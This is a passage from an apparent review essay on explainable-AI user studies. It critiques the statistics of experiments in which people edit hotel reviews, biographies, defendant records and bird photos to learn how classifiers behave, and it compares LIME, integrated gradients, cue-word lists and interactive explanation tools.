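| LIME | 0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| Integrated gradients | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| Student coefficients | +3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| Student coefficients and cue words | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

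The cue words had a clear effect on editing. The estimate of 14.3 points is five times its standard error, so it would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The regression has a term for the cohort but none for the individual participant. If the researchers entered each review as a separate observation, as seems likely, they treated ten edits by one person as if they came from ten people, and the true intervals are wider. Even at twice the width, the interval for the cue words would run from 3.1 to 25.5 points and exclude zero.

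The effect of the student's highlights without the list is uncertain in the test phase. The interval for the reduction in BERT's confidence includes zero, and its width implies a p-value of about .09. Arora and colleagues write that these highlights helped people lower BERT's confidence in both training and test, but only the training result is statistically significant. The test comparison would be worth repeating with more people.

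LIME made no significant difference, but the data make a benefit of more than about 3 points unlikely, while a loss of up to 8.6 points remains possible. Integrated gradients could have helped by as much as 6.6 points, which would be a worthwhile gain. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence against LIME than against integrated gradients, at least for this classifier and these settings.

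The interval for the cue words makes a gain of more than 3.6 points in simulation unlikely, although the same people became much better at editing. For the student's highlights alone, a gain of nearly 9 points is still possible, because groups of 25 are too small to detect modest differences. The interval for integrated gradients looks like a misprint, because its midpoint is −3.4 and the estimate is −1.2, while all the other intervals are centered on their estimates.

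Arora and colleagues did not directly test what the list added to the student's highlights. The difference between the two estimates is 9.3 points of confidence reduction. If the margin of error is about the same as for their other comparisons, the interval runs from roughly 3.6 to 15 points, so the list probably had an effect. No group had the list alone, and people might have done just as well without the highlights.

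### The logistic regression groups

The simpler classifier should have been the easier one to explain, but its results were weaker:

| | No explanation | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Flip rate in training | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Flip rate in test | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Confidence reduction in training (points) | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| Confidence reduction in test (points) | 5.9 | 8.9 |

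While the highlights were visible, the group with them flipped more than four times as many reviews as the group without them. Once the highlights disappeared, the two groups flipped almost the same number.

Arora and colleagues report only one result inconsistently, the difference in confidence reduction during the test. In the text of the version they posted in August 2022, they give the difference as 3.0 points and call it significant at the .05 level. In the regression table of the same version, they give it as 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and mark it as significant only at the .1 level. The interval implies a p-value of about .07.

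The p-value would fall below .05 with either a one-sided test, which checks only whether the highlights helped and not whether they did harm, or a simple comparison of the two averages without the adjustment for cohorts. The researchers describe neither as their method, yet the abstract presents the larger reduction as one of the main findings. It is a small effect that may or may not exist.

The two editing measures can also move in opposite directions. People without explanations flipped more reviews in the test than in training (15.0% against 8.2%) but lowered the classifier's confidence by less (5.9 points against 8.0). This is probably because the test included more reviews with a confidence close to 50%.

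### How much of the benefit lasted

Comparing each group with the one that had no explanation, first in training and then in the test, shows how much of the benefit depended on seeing the explanation:

| Classifier and explanation | Extra confidence reduction in training (points) | Extra confidence reduction in test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coefficients | 13.8 | 2.9 |
| BERT, LIME | −0.3 | −2.9 |
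| BERT, integrated gradients | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| BERT, student coefficients | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| BERT, student coefficients and cue words | 19.1 | 14.3 |

The cue-word group kept about three quarters of its advantage. The group that saw the logistic regression's coefficients kept about a fifth, although its highlights were exact and the cue words came from an imperfect copy of BERT. Exactness evidently mattered less for the test than whether people could remember what they had seen and apply it to a new review. A list of 40 words that stays the same through 20 reviews is easy to study, whereas highlights change with every review and people have to work out for themselves which words recur.

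The training results matter more for someone who will always have the explanation on screen. In those results, exact coefficients were very useful and integrated gradients helped a little. The evidence for integrated gradients is thin, because its two significant training results would not remain significant after correcting for 25 comparisons (five explanations on five outcomes).

### Which words people edited

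Every edit was on record, so Arora and colleagues could check whether people paid attention to the highlights. They took the 20% of words with the strongest highlighting in each review and calculated the share of deletions and substitutions that involved them. If people had chosen words at random, the share would have been about 20%. The actual figures were:

| Explanation | First deletion | First substitution | All deletions | All substitutions |
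|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression coefficients | 48.5% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 41.8% |
| LIME | 56.8% | 67.2% | 39.2% | 49.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.1% | 50.8% | 32.4% | 45.9% |
| Student coefficients | 42.5% | 47.1% | 33.9% | 42.4% |

People with LIME highlights followed them most closely at first but gained nothing from it, so LIME's failure in this experiment can't be due to people ignoring it. Edits to the words it highlighted also contributed less to lowering BERT's confidence than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student. One possible reason is that LIME estimates a word's effect from versions of the review with many other words missing, whereas participants changed a few words and had to keep the meaning.

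Random choice is a lenient benchmark, though, because people who have to preserve the meaning of a review will avoid some words and favor others even when nothing is highlighted. Many would probably start with a phrase like "My husband and I", which the rules let them change. A better benchmark would be how often the group without explanations edited the words that LIME would have highlighted, which the researchers could calculate from their logs.

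In the cue-word group, about one edit in five used a word from the list:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions that contained a cue word | 17.1% | 18.2% |
| Deletions that contained a cue word | 21.2% | 23.7% |

The shares did not fall when the list disappeared, so people seem to have remembered at least part of it. The insertions matter because the list can suggest words to add, while highlights can only show which words to remove. The shares would be easier to interpret alongside those for people who never saw the list, since common words on it would turn up in their edits too.

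### Why the cue words worked

The cue words summarize far more evidence than a participant could collect. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the outputs for about 225 different inputs, a third of them during the test. The student learned from BERT's outputs on 13,700 reviews, about 60 times as many. Each participant's inputs were also less varied, because they were all versions of the same 30 reviews.

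A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a word appears in 10% of reviews, and someone wants to know what share of those reviews BERT labels fake. Among 13,700 reviews, 1,370 contain the word. If the true share is about one half, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.25 / 1,370) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points. Among 30 reviews, only three contain the word, and the standard error is 29 points. The larger collection can reveal that a word raises the share of "fake" labels from 50% to 55%. A person reading 30 reviews has no chance of noticing it.

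Editing makes up for some of this, because deleting a word isolates its effect. But each test takes an edit, and 225 edits cover only a small part of a vocabulary of several thousand words. The student model ranks the whole vocabulary and supplies the 20 words at each end of the ranking.

The number of queries can't be the whole explanation, because LIME uses many queries too. Arora and colleagues don't report how many altered samples they used. If they used 5,000 per explanation, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they timed LIME, the highlights on the 20 training reviews summarized 100,000 of BERT's outputs and still didn't help. But for each explanation, LIME queries only variations of one review, and participants then had to edit a different review. The student's queries covered thousands of separate reviews, so its list described patterns likely to recur in the test.

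An experimenter could separate the effect of the amount of evidence from that of its format by training another student model on only 225 of BERT's outputs and giving its top 40 words to a new group. If that list worked almost as well as the original, the advantage would come from having a short list of words. If not, it would come from the thousands of additional outputs used to train the original student.

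A simulated participant could provide a cheaper first test. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns from the same explanations people see and answers the same questions. The study compared the algorithm with human participants, 20 for each type of explanation, to check that it was a reasonable guide. A similar algorithm could learn from one participant's 225 inputs and outputs. Its score would indicate how much the participant could have learned from them with perfect memory and attention.

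### What the design leaves open

The cue-word condition was the most successful, but because every participant could edit, this result does not show whether editing teaches more than a static explanation. People might learn just as much from reading the list of cue words without editing any reviews.

The highlights in this experiment changed after each edit, so they were not strictly static explanations. Someone who deleted "family" saw the new confidence and a new set of highlights. LIME's poor result therefore applies to highlights that people could explore. A fixed set would presumably have done no better, but the experiment didn't include one.

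Editing stopped when the label flipped, so groups with better explanations may have had less practice. The cue-word group flipped 40.6% of its training reviews, compared with 15.0% for the group with no explanation. Arora and colleagues report only an overall average of 7.5 edits, not a figure for each group. If the cue-word group made fewer edits than the others, its advantage is more impressive, because it learned more with less practice.

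The validity of the edits is another concern. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 crowdworkers to make a sentiment classifier misjudge film reviews by replacing single words. They saw the classifier's output after every change, along with highlights showing how much its confidence depended on each word. When they had to preserve the sentiment and grammar, they flipped the classifier's prediction for 49% of 170 reviews. But independent raters found that only 58% of these reviews still expressed the original sentiment, compared with 90% of the reviews where the crowdworkers failed to flip the prediction. Only about 28% of the attempts therefore flipped the prediction while preserving the sentiment.

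The researchers checked the edits themselves and report no independent ratings. Invalid edits may have been more likely in the cue-word group, because inserting a listed word can easily add a new detail about the stay. If the researchers accepted more invalid edits in that group, part of its advantage would come from edits that broke the rules.

The film-review study also suggests that flip rates depend on the material and the time allowed. Its participants flipped four times as many reviews as the hotel group that had no explanations. They had highlights, had to make at least 15 attempts per review and had no three-minute limit. Those who succeeded needed 10.9 attempts on average, compared with 7.5 edits per review in the hotel experiment. Perhaps most importantly, people know which words make a film review sound negative. Mozes and colleagues report that academic researchers in the field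 flipped fewer reviews than the crowdworkers, so technical knowledge apparently didn't help much.

### Later studies and criticism

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, and experiments with people are rare in this field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted 253 papers from the previous decade that made claims about explaining AI to people. Only 128 of them, or 0.7% of all papers on explainable AI, had tested anything on human subjects.

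The closest later experiment used images. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, asked people with machine-learning experience to predict whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's output. The classifier detected trains and buses. Participants first studied 32 pairs of original and blurred images with the outputs for both. Some groups saw highlighted areas only during this training, as in the hotel experiment:

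| Highlights during training | Accuracy in test | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | ±11.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | ±12.3 |
| GradCAM | 63.1% | ±10.4 |
| Artificial "oracle" | 54.2% | ±11.6 |

SmoothGrad and GradCAM are common methods for highlighting images. The oracle, which the researchers had designed to point to the right answer by simple rules, didn't help either. None of the differences was significant, though Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect minor gains. In a second task, people had to choose the better of two classifiers, one of which reacted to cars instead of trains and buses. The oracle made people more likely to describe this flaw (41.7%, compared with 16.7% without highlights) but did not significantly improve their choices. As with the cue words, people learned something from the oracle that they didn't use in their predictions.

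Other experiments also found little or no improvement in simulation. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), people already matched the model's outputs well without explanations, and did about equally well after seeing them. The 28 participants in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw the model's explanations, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

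Participants in *Incremental XAI* (2024) predicted the dollar amounts that an AI system would produce, and those who had trained with a global explanation made the largest errors, by about $97,000 on average. This does not contradict the cue-word result, because the task was simulation, which the cue words did not improve either. In both this study and the hotel experiment, local explanations helped people while they were visible but not once they were gone.

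*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment in which people had to decide for themselves whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME highlights reliably improved their decisions, but so did highlights on random words. Arora and colleagues had no group with random highlights, so the small training benefit of integrated gradients might come partly from having any words marked at all. However, LIME's highlights brought no such benefit in their experiment.

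Criticism of the experiment has been mild. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, cite it as an example of research that tests people on simplified tasks instead of realistic ones. They argue that only realistic tasks can settle whether explanations help in the situations developers intend them for. The criticism is fair for guessing a classifier's label, which few people need to do, but less fair for the editing test, since people who write fake reviews have a reason to learn how to get them past a filter. Neither test measures how well an explanation would help a review site's moderator decide which flagged reviews to remove.

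## Editing as an aid to decisions

A moderator deciding whether to delete a hotel review wants to know whether the review is fake, and the classifier's output is only evidence about that. In experiments on such decisions, participants judge the true answer with a model's help. Their score measures how often they are right, whether or not they could have predicted the model's output, so it isn't a direct test of simulation.

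Someone can make better decisions without understanding the model any better. When there are two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

m · a + (1 − m)(1 − o)

Here m is the share of predictions the model gets right, a is the share of correct predictions the person accepts, and o is the share of wrong predictions the person accepts, which researchers call overtrust. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time. Someone who accepts 60% of its predictions at random scores 54%, and someone who accepts 80% at random scores 62% despite knowing no more about the model. An explanation that reveals a model's weaknesses should lower o without lowering a.

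A person can also understand a model without making better decisions. When the label is already on the screen, being able to predict it is useful only if the same knowledge helps the person notice when the label is wrong.

People may also pay less attention to a model when they make decisions. A simulation test forces them to study its behavior, whereas in a decision they can accept or ignore its advice without examining it. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on the fat content of meals, people who judged the meals themselves mostly preferred the list of ingredients, but 62% of those who predicted the AI's answers preferred the explanation that showed similar meals. The researchers suspect that preferences reversed because of this difference in attention.

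### Inferring a profession from a biography

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* reports by far the largest of these experiments. Liu, Lai and Tan tested editing on one text task and two tasks with tabular data. In the text task, participants read a short online biography and decided whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The researchers chose these five professions because a classifier tended to confuse them.

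The researchers used a linear classifier that gave each word a fixed weight for each profession. They trained it only on biographies of at least 281 characters, but half of the test biographies were shorter. They expected people to be better at catching the classifier's mistakes on texts unlike its training texts.

Static help showed the predicted profession and highlighted the ten most important words. With interactive help, people could also delete words to see whether the prediction changed, use a slider to highlight more or fewer words, and search a table of every word's weight in the biography.

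Participants first worked through five training biographies. They guessed each profession, learned the right answer, and took a short quiz on which words counted for and against the classifier's prediction. In one example the correct answer was "she", which the classifier treated as a sign of a teacher. Participants then judged 20 new biographies. The researchers varied the help separately in the two phases and assigned 216 crowdworkers to each of six groups, or 1,296 people in all:

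| Group | Help in training | Help in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None/none | None (two examples only) | None |
| Static/none | Static | None |
| Static/static | Static | Static |
| Interactive/none | Interactive | None |
| Interactive/static | Interactive | Static |
| Interactive/interactive | Interactive | Interactive |

People without help named the right profession for 63.5% of the longer biographies and 68.4% of the shorter ones. The classifier got 84.1% and 76.6% of the same biographies right. The three groups that had help during the test did better than the three that didn't, although on the shorter biographies the interactive/static group did not do significantly better than the none/none group.

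Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups that had help in the test, whether interactive or static, on either the longer or the shorter biographies. Interactive help also did not make people less likely to accept wrong predictions. All six groups were significantly less accurate than the classifier alone, so the people who could see its predictions would have done better by accepting every one.

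The experiment could have missed a small benefit. Suppose the average accuracy is 75% and people's underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. Scores on ten biographies then have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of 1.6 points. After a correction for comparing every pair of groups, a difference would have to reach about 4.6 points to be significant. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points, but it would almost certainly have detected a gain of eight points, which was about the size of editing's lead over the static display of the model's inner workings in the university admissions experiment.

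Once the help was gone, participants who had trained with either kind of it (the static/none and interactive/none groups) did not do detectably better than people who had received no help at all. This part of the experiment most resembles the hotel-review study, where a list of cue words still helped people edit reviews after the list was removed. But participants here trained on only five biographies, compared with 20 hotel reviews, and had no fixed list to study. They might also have learned something about the classifier that didn't help them judge professions. A simulation test after training would have shown whether they had.

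Sessions also took longer with interactive help. Across all three tasks, they typically lasted about 12 minutes with it and 7 minutes without it. The 7-minute figure seems to include the none/none group, which had fewer training examples, so editing itself may have added less than five minutes.

### Why editing had little to add

The biography classifier was poorly suited to showing the advantages of editing because it was linear. Deleting a word only removed a weight that the interactive table already listed, and the static highlights marked the words with the largest weights. Editing could therefore confirm what the explanation had shown but reveal little more.

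The tool allowed only deletions, so participants could not change "she" to "he" in a teacher's biography. That change would have tested more directly whether the classifier relied on gender.

In Liu and colleagues' pilot study, one participant said of the editing tool, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used it only for the first few examples, then saw no need for it. The 15 pilot participants were thinking aloud, which may have made them more thorough than the crowdworkers. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals, the participants' preferences resembled those of people in the simulation task, apparently because talking made them examine the explanations more carefully.

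The interactive version also bundled deletion with a slider and a table, so one feature could have helped while another distracted people.

More seriously, no group saw the classifier's predictions without an explanation, so the benefit of help in the test may have come entirely from the predicted profession. Buçinca and colleagues included such a group. Their participants judged 46% of meals correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% when they also saw explanations, so most of the improvement came from the recommendations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes another way to separate the two effects, by revealing the prediction and the explanation at different stages of the same decision.

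### Higher ratings without better decisions

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sets of records about criminal defendants, with the same six groups and 1,296 participants for each set. In one task, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court; in the other, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each record had seven attributes, including age, race and sex or gender. Interactive help let participants change any attribute and see the new prediction.

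The models were again linear. The researchers trained them on older defendants and tested them on both older and younger ones. Without help, people were nearly as accurate as the models:

| Task and defendants | People alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation, 25 and over | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial violation, under 25 | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending, 26 and over | 60.0% | 65.5% |
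| Reoffending, under 26 | 54.5% | 56.1% |

No form of help significantly changed accuracy in either task. Interactive help in the test didn't reduce overtrust. In the pretrial task, the interactive/interactive group accepted wrong predictions more often than any other group, though not significantly more often than the static/static group.

In both crime-prediction tasks, the interactive/interactive group was nevertheless significantly more likely than the static/static group to call the help in the test useful. The biography task showed no significant difference (p = .6). Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive help made predicting crime seem easier, since most people have no experience of it.

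Another comparison from the reoffending task suggests that such ratings may be a poor measure of the help itself. The static/static and interactive/static groups had identical help in the test, but people who had trained with interactive help were significantly more likely to call the test help useful, though their decisions were no more accurate. Perhaps practice with editing made the highlights easier to read, or only made people feel that they understood them.

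*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) discusses an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who are given an explanation overestimate how well they understand a model. Editing could strengthen this illusion, since each response to a change feels like a small discovery. In the exit survey, participants estimated how many of their answers were right. Comparing these estimates with their scores would show whether interactive help made them overconfident, but Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

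Ratings of usefulness still matter to a company deciding what to build, because people are more likely to use a tool they like, even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

### Does editing reinforce bias?

To find out why interactive help had not improved decisions, Liu and colleagues asked participants in the two crime tasks which three attributes had most influenced their predictions. They combined the three groups with interactive training and compared them with the two groups that had only static help. These differences were significant:

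| Task | Named more often after interactive help | Named less often |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | Age, offense type | Prior convictions |
| Reoffending | Race, sex | Charge degree |

They concluded that interactive explanations might reinforce existing human biases. They present this as a preliminary finding, and the evidence for it is thin.

Liu and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs only at the end, not beforehand, so their study cannot show that editing reinforced a bias. Participants who named race may have held that view from the start, or they may have learned from the interface that the model used race. Both versions of the interface marked race as counting for or against a prediction, and the interactive version also gave its weight. Naming race could therefore mean that a participant had understood the model.

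It could also reflect a real pattern in the data. In the reoffending records, race was among the three attributes most strongly correlated with the outcome, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this might partly justify naming it. This correlation in arrest data makes it harder to say the participants were mistaken about the data, though it doesn't make using race in a decision fair.

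Different demographic attributes gained importance in the two tasks, age in one and race and sex in the other. Offense type also rose, but it isn't demographic. Because every participant had to name exactly three attributes, a rise for one forces a fall for another, so the decline of prior convictions and charge degree is partly the same finding as the rise of the other attributes.

The comparison also mixes the effect of interactivity with the effect of having help during the test. Two of the three interactive groups had help, compared with one of the two static groups. Comparing interactive/none with static/none, and interactive/interactive with static/static, would avoid this.

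The answers don't show how people treated actual defendants. Liu and colleagues looked for a link to decisions and found that when people disagreed with the model in the pretrial task, those in the interactive/interactive group were wrong more often than those in the interactive/none group. The difference was not significant, and because both groups had trained with editing, it can't show how the effect of editing compares with that of static help.

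A stronger test would show participants pairs of defendants who differ only in race, mixed in with others so the pairs are hard to notice. If people with the editing tool judged the two defendants in each pair more differently than people with static help did, editing would have increased the influence of race on their decisions. A survey before training would show whether the increase was greatest among people who already thought race was relevant.

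The results are even less informative about text, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask the question in the biography task, where thousands of words could have been on the list. The possibility is still worth taking seriously because people tend to run tests that they expect to confirm their ideas. Someone who believes that young defendants are dangerous might lower the age in several profiles, see the predicted risk rise, and never check whether the number of prior arrests matters more. Static explanations carry a similar risk. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* cites evidence that explanations can allow misconceptions to persist, and participants in the pilot study rejected predictions when the explanation contradicted their intuition.

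### Correcting a fact-checking program

Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018) built a fact-checking program that let users adjust its estimates. In *Believe it or not*, they warned that this might create "self-constructed echo chambers" in which people change a model's output to suit their opinions.

The program takes a claim, such as that the golfer Tiger Woods was suspended after failing a drug test, and finds news articles about it. It estimates from each headline whether the article supports or denies the claim. It also estimates how reliable each source is, then combines these estimates to predict whether the claim is true. In the experiment, 51 people saw the estimates as fixed values. Another 58 could adjust them with sliders and see how the prediction changed.

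This comparison is cleaner than the one in the biography task because the two interfaces differed only in the sliders. But it is less direct evidence about editing text, since people changed the program's interpretation of an article rather than the article itself.

Participants judged five claims and won or lost up to 20 points on each, depending on how confident they were. Those with sliders scored 1.7 points more per claim on average, but the difference was not significant (p = .17, 95% interval about −0.7 to 4.1). The advantage appeared on the three claims where the program was less accurate. On the other two, the weaker performers with sliders did worse than the weaker performers without them.

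The Tiger Woods claim shows how the sliders could help. Many of the articles denied it, but the program misclassified 80% of the articles. Its training data contained many articles that supported a different claim about Woods, so it apparently learned to treat his name as a sign of support. Anyone who read the headlines could correct the error. People improved the prediction here by adding knowledge the program lacked, which is a different benefit from learning how the program works.

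About 79% of the slider group used the sliders on the first claim, but only about 45% did on each of the last three. Within that group, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues found no difference in points between people who moved the sliders and people who didn't. They suggest that people learned to question the program after seeing it fail on the first claim, even when they left the sliders alone. This explanation is plausible but untested, because participants chose whether to use the sliders. The paper also doesn't report whether people moved the sliders toward the answer they already believed, so its warning about echo chambers remains a hypothesis.

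### Steering an image classifier

Crowdworkers may not know how to explore a model. For *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues therefore recruited 18 people who knew about machine learning, most of them graduate students in the field. The participants made 1,400 decisions about photographs of birds.

The classifier, CHM-Corr, first finds the 50 training photos most similar to a new one. It then divides the new photo into a grid of 49 patches and compares them with the corresponding patches in those photos to choose a species. The static explanation showed five photos of the predicted species and marked the patches that matched best. The interactive version, CHM-Corr++, also let people choose which patches the classifier used and see the new prediction and explanation. Leaving out patches, like deleting words from a text, removes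 information without adding any.

In one example, the classifier mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only patches of the bird's body. It gave the right species when the user added patches that included the beak.

Participants had to accept or reject the classifier's original prediction. The researchers chose photos so that half of these predictions were wrong, which means that guessing would score 50%. The accuracy of people's decisions was:

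| Original prediction | Static explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| All | 72.7% | 73.6% |

The overall difference of 0.9 points was not significant (p = .75). The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from roughly −5 to +6 points, so the study can't rule out a useful gain. The interval is probably too narrow, because the reported test appears to treat 70 sets of 20 decisions as independent, although only 18 people produced them.

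A breakdown by what happened after people steered the classifier is more revealing. From the reported accuracies, it is possible to work out how often people accepted the original prediction:

| Original prediction | Result of steering | Accepted the original |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Prediction stayed the same | 91% |
| Correct | Prediction changed | 75% |
| Wrong | Prediction stayed the same | 47% |
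| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 38% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 35% |

People evidently trusted a prediction more when it stayed the same after their edits. This helped them when a correct prediction stayed the same or a wrong one changed, and hurt them in the opposite cases. The photos in each row also differ in ways other than the result of steering, so steering may not account for all of the variation.

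Whether a prediction survived editing was a reasonable but not strong clue to whether it was correct. Judging from the averages, about three quarters of the correct predictions survived, along with 30% to 45% of the wrong ones. Someone who accepted only the predictions that survived, and all of them, would have been right about 64% to 73% of the time, no better than people with static explanations. To do better, participants would have had to combine this clue with what they could see in the photos.

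Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The birds were usually large and centered, so the classifier was already using the right part of the image. If the right species was not among the 50 similar photos, no choice of patches could produce it. Participants also steered the classifier only about twice per photo, which gave them little chance to discover general patterns.

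The study makes it less likely that interactive help failed in the biography task only because participants lacked training or the classifier was linear. It can't show whether replacing words would help people judge a text, because CHM-Corr++ let users hide parts of an image, such as a cardinal's beak, but not replace them.

The wider literature is more favorable to interaction. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023), a review of 48 studies with human users, concludes that interactive explanations improve perceived usefulness and the performance of people working with an AI, but take longer. Its findings on overconfidence are mixed. The review covers many kinds of interaction, and an interface that helps people find relevant information could improve their decisions even if editing does not. The results on editing therefore may not apply to interactive explanations in general.

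### What people like and dislike about editing

*Interactivity x Explainability* studied how people use different kinds of interaction and did not compare decision accuracy. It had 24 participants, six for each combination of high or low knowledge of machine learning and high or low knowledge of birds. Each participant tried 12 mock explanations of a bird classifier's predictions during video calls of 90 to 100 minutes.

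The 12 explanations combined three types with four formats. Heatmaps colored the important areas of a photo, concept explanations scored features such as wings, and prototype explanations matched parts of the photo with parts of training images. Each type came in a static format and in three interactive ones:

| Format | What people could do |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Hide or show parts of the explanation according to their importance |
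| Overlays | Point at part of the explanation to see the name or location of a body part |
| Counterfactuals | Change features of the bird and see the new prediction and explanation |

Participants preferred overlays to both static explanations and counterfactuals, which let them edit the input. They rated counterfactuals as having more excess information than any other format, and half found them overwhelming. Eleven participants struggled to tell which edit had caused which change, because one edit could alter the prediction and several parts of the explanation at once.

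Most participants dealt with this systematically. In 61 of the 72 trials with counterfactuals, they changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying the next. The researchers recommend that designers consider limiting people to one edit at a time, which would suit beginners but hide features that matter only in combination.

Editing helped some people understand the explanation itself. Sixteen participants found the static concept explanations confusing, partly because these crossed out features absent from the photo. Six people changed features of the bird, saw how the explanation changed, and then understood it more accurately. This suggests a use for editing that the biography experiment was unlikely to detect, because its highlights were simple and its training quiz already checked whether people could read them.

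These observations are useful for designing an editing session, but they can't explain why editing failed to improve decisions elsewhere. Participants had about two minutes with each explanation and answered questions about which body parts mattered most and least. They did not have to decide whether the classifier was right. The explanations were also mock-ups, so participants had no real model to learn about. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the formats, even though most participants had called counterfactuals useful for understanding its reasoning.

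The researchers also warn that people might keep editing an image until the explanation matches what they already believed. They didn't test for this, but records of editing sessions would make a test possible. If participants state their view before they start, researchers can check whether they stop soon after the model's output matches that view and continue for longer when it doesn't.

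## Exploring a model by asking questions

People can ask a system what would happen if an input were different, instead of editing the input themselves. A loan officer might ask "What if this applicant earned more?" and get the new prediction. Asking can take less work than editing, and the same system can answer other questions, such as why the model made its prediction. But the designers decide which questions the system accepts, and software writes the answers.

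Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, compared the main kinds of question. More than 200 people studied examples of a system's inputs and outputs. In one version, the system used readings such as heart rate to infer whether someone was exercising. Some participants had no explanations, and each of the others had answers to one kind of question:

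| Question | What the answer contained |
|---|---|
| Why? | The conditions that led to the output |
| Why not? | The reasons the system did not give a different output |
| How to? | The conditions that would produce a chosen output |
| What if? | The output for a different set of readings |

A test afterwards measured how well people understood the system. People who got answers to "why" questions did best and also trusted the system more, while those who got answers to "what if" questions did less well.

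"Why" answers have an advantage over what-if answers when the system follows a simple rule. Suppose the system reports exercise whenever the heart rate is above 120. A "why" answer can give that threshold, but a what-if answer gives only the output for one more input. Finding the threshold among 128 possible heart rates would take seven what-if questions, even if each one cut the remaining range in half. A neural text classifier has no such rule, so its "why" answers are approximations such as highlighted words. The advantage of "why" answers might therefore be smaller for text.

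### What the system decides for the user

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022), by Slack, Krishna and colleagues, describes a system that answers typed questions about models for tabular data. A language model translates each question into a small set of commands, and the system runs them and puts the results into a prepared sentence. In one example, a user asks what would happen if patients over 30 had a body mass index 10 points higher. The system selects those patients, changes the value and reruns the model, and the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

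A system for exploring a hotel review classifier could replace "my family and I" with "we" in every review and report how many labels changed. This would describe the classifier's global behavior, which someone who edits one review at a time could not easily learn.

The system may translate a question into the wrong commands and answer a different question. On test questions about three datasets, the best translation model produced exactly the intended commands 64% to 77% of the time. In the experiment with users, Slack and colleagues counted only six failures among more than 1,000 messages, but this count can leave out errors that nobody noticed.

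Language models that write the answers can introduce further errors. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced TalkToModel's prepared sentences with replies from a language model, which called explanation software to get its results. In tests on two other tasks, the software's output fully supported 93.6% and 91.5% of the replies. At those rates, someone who asked 20 questions would get, on average, one or two replies containing something the software had not reported. An editing box avoids both problems because it shows the classifier's output for exactly the text the user typed.

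Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals each tried to answer five questions with each tool. The health workers correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 66.1% of those they completed with the dashboard. They gave up on more questions with the dashboard. Counting abandoned questions as wrong lowers the figures to 79% and 49%. A typical answer took 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

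These differences are large, but participants kept the tools open while they answered. For example, one question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. The experiment shows that people could look up such facts more easily in a dialogue, but not that they could predict the model's output afterwards.

### The same explanations, as a report or a dialogue

Mindlin and colleagues tested how well people could predict a model's output, and those who had asked questions did better than those who had read a report. They recruited 200 lay participants online. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used attributes such as age, occupation and investment gains to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

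Participants began by predicting the model's output for a set of people, using only their intuition. The researchers included this pre-test partly because Cheng and colleagues had not measured intuition in their admissions experiment. In the learning phase, participants guessed the output for a profile, saw the model's prediction and studied explanations of it. They then predicted the output for an altered version of the profile, with the changes marked. At the end, they predicted the model's output for the people from the pre-test again, without any help.

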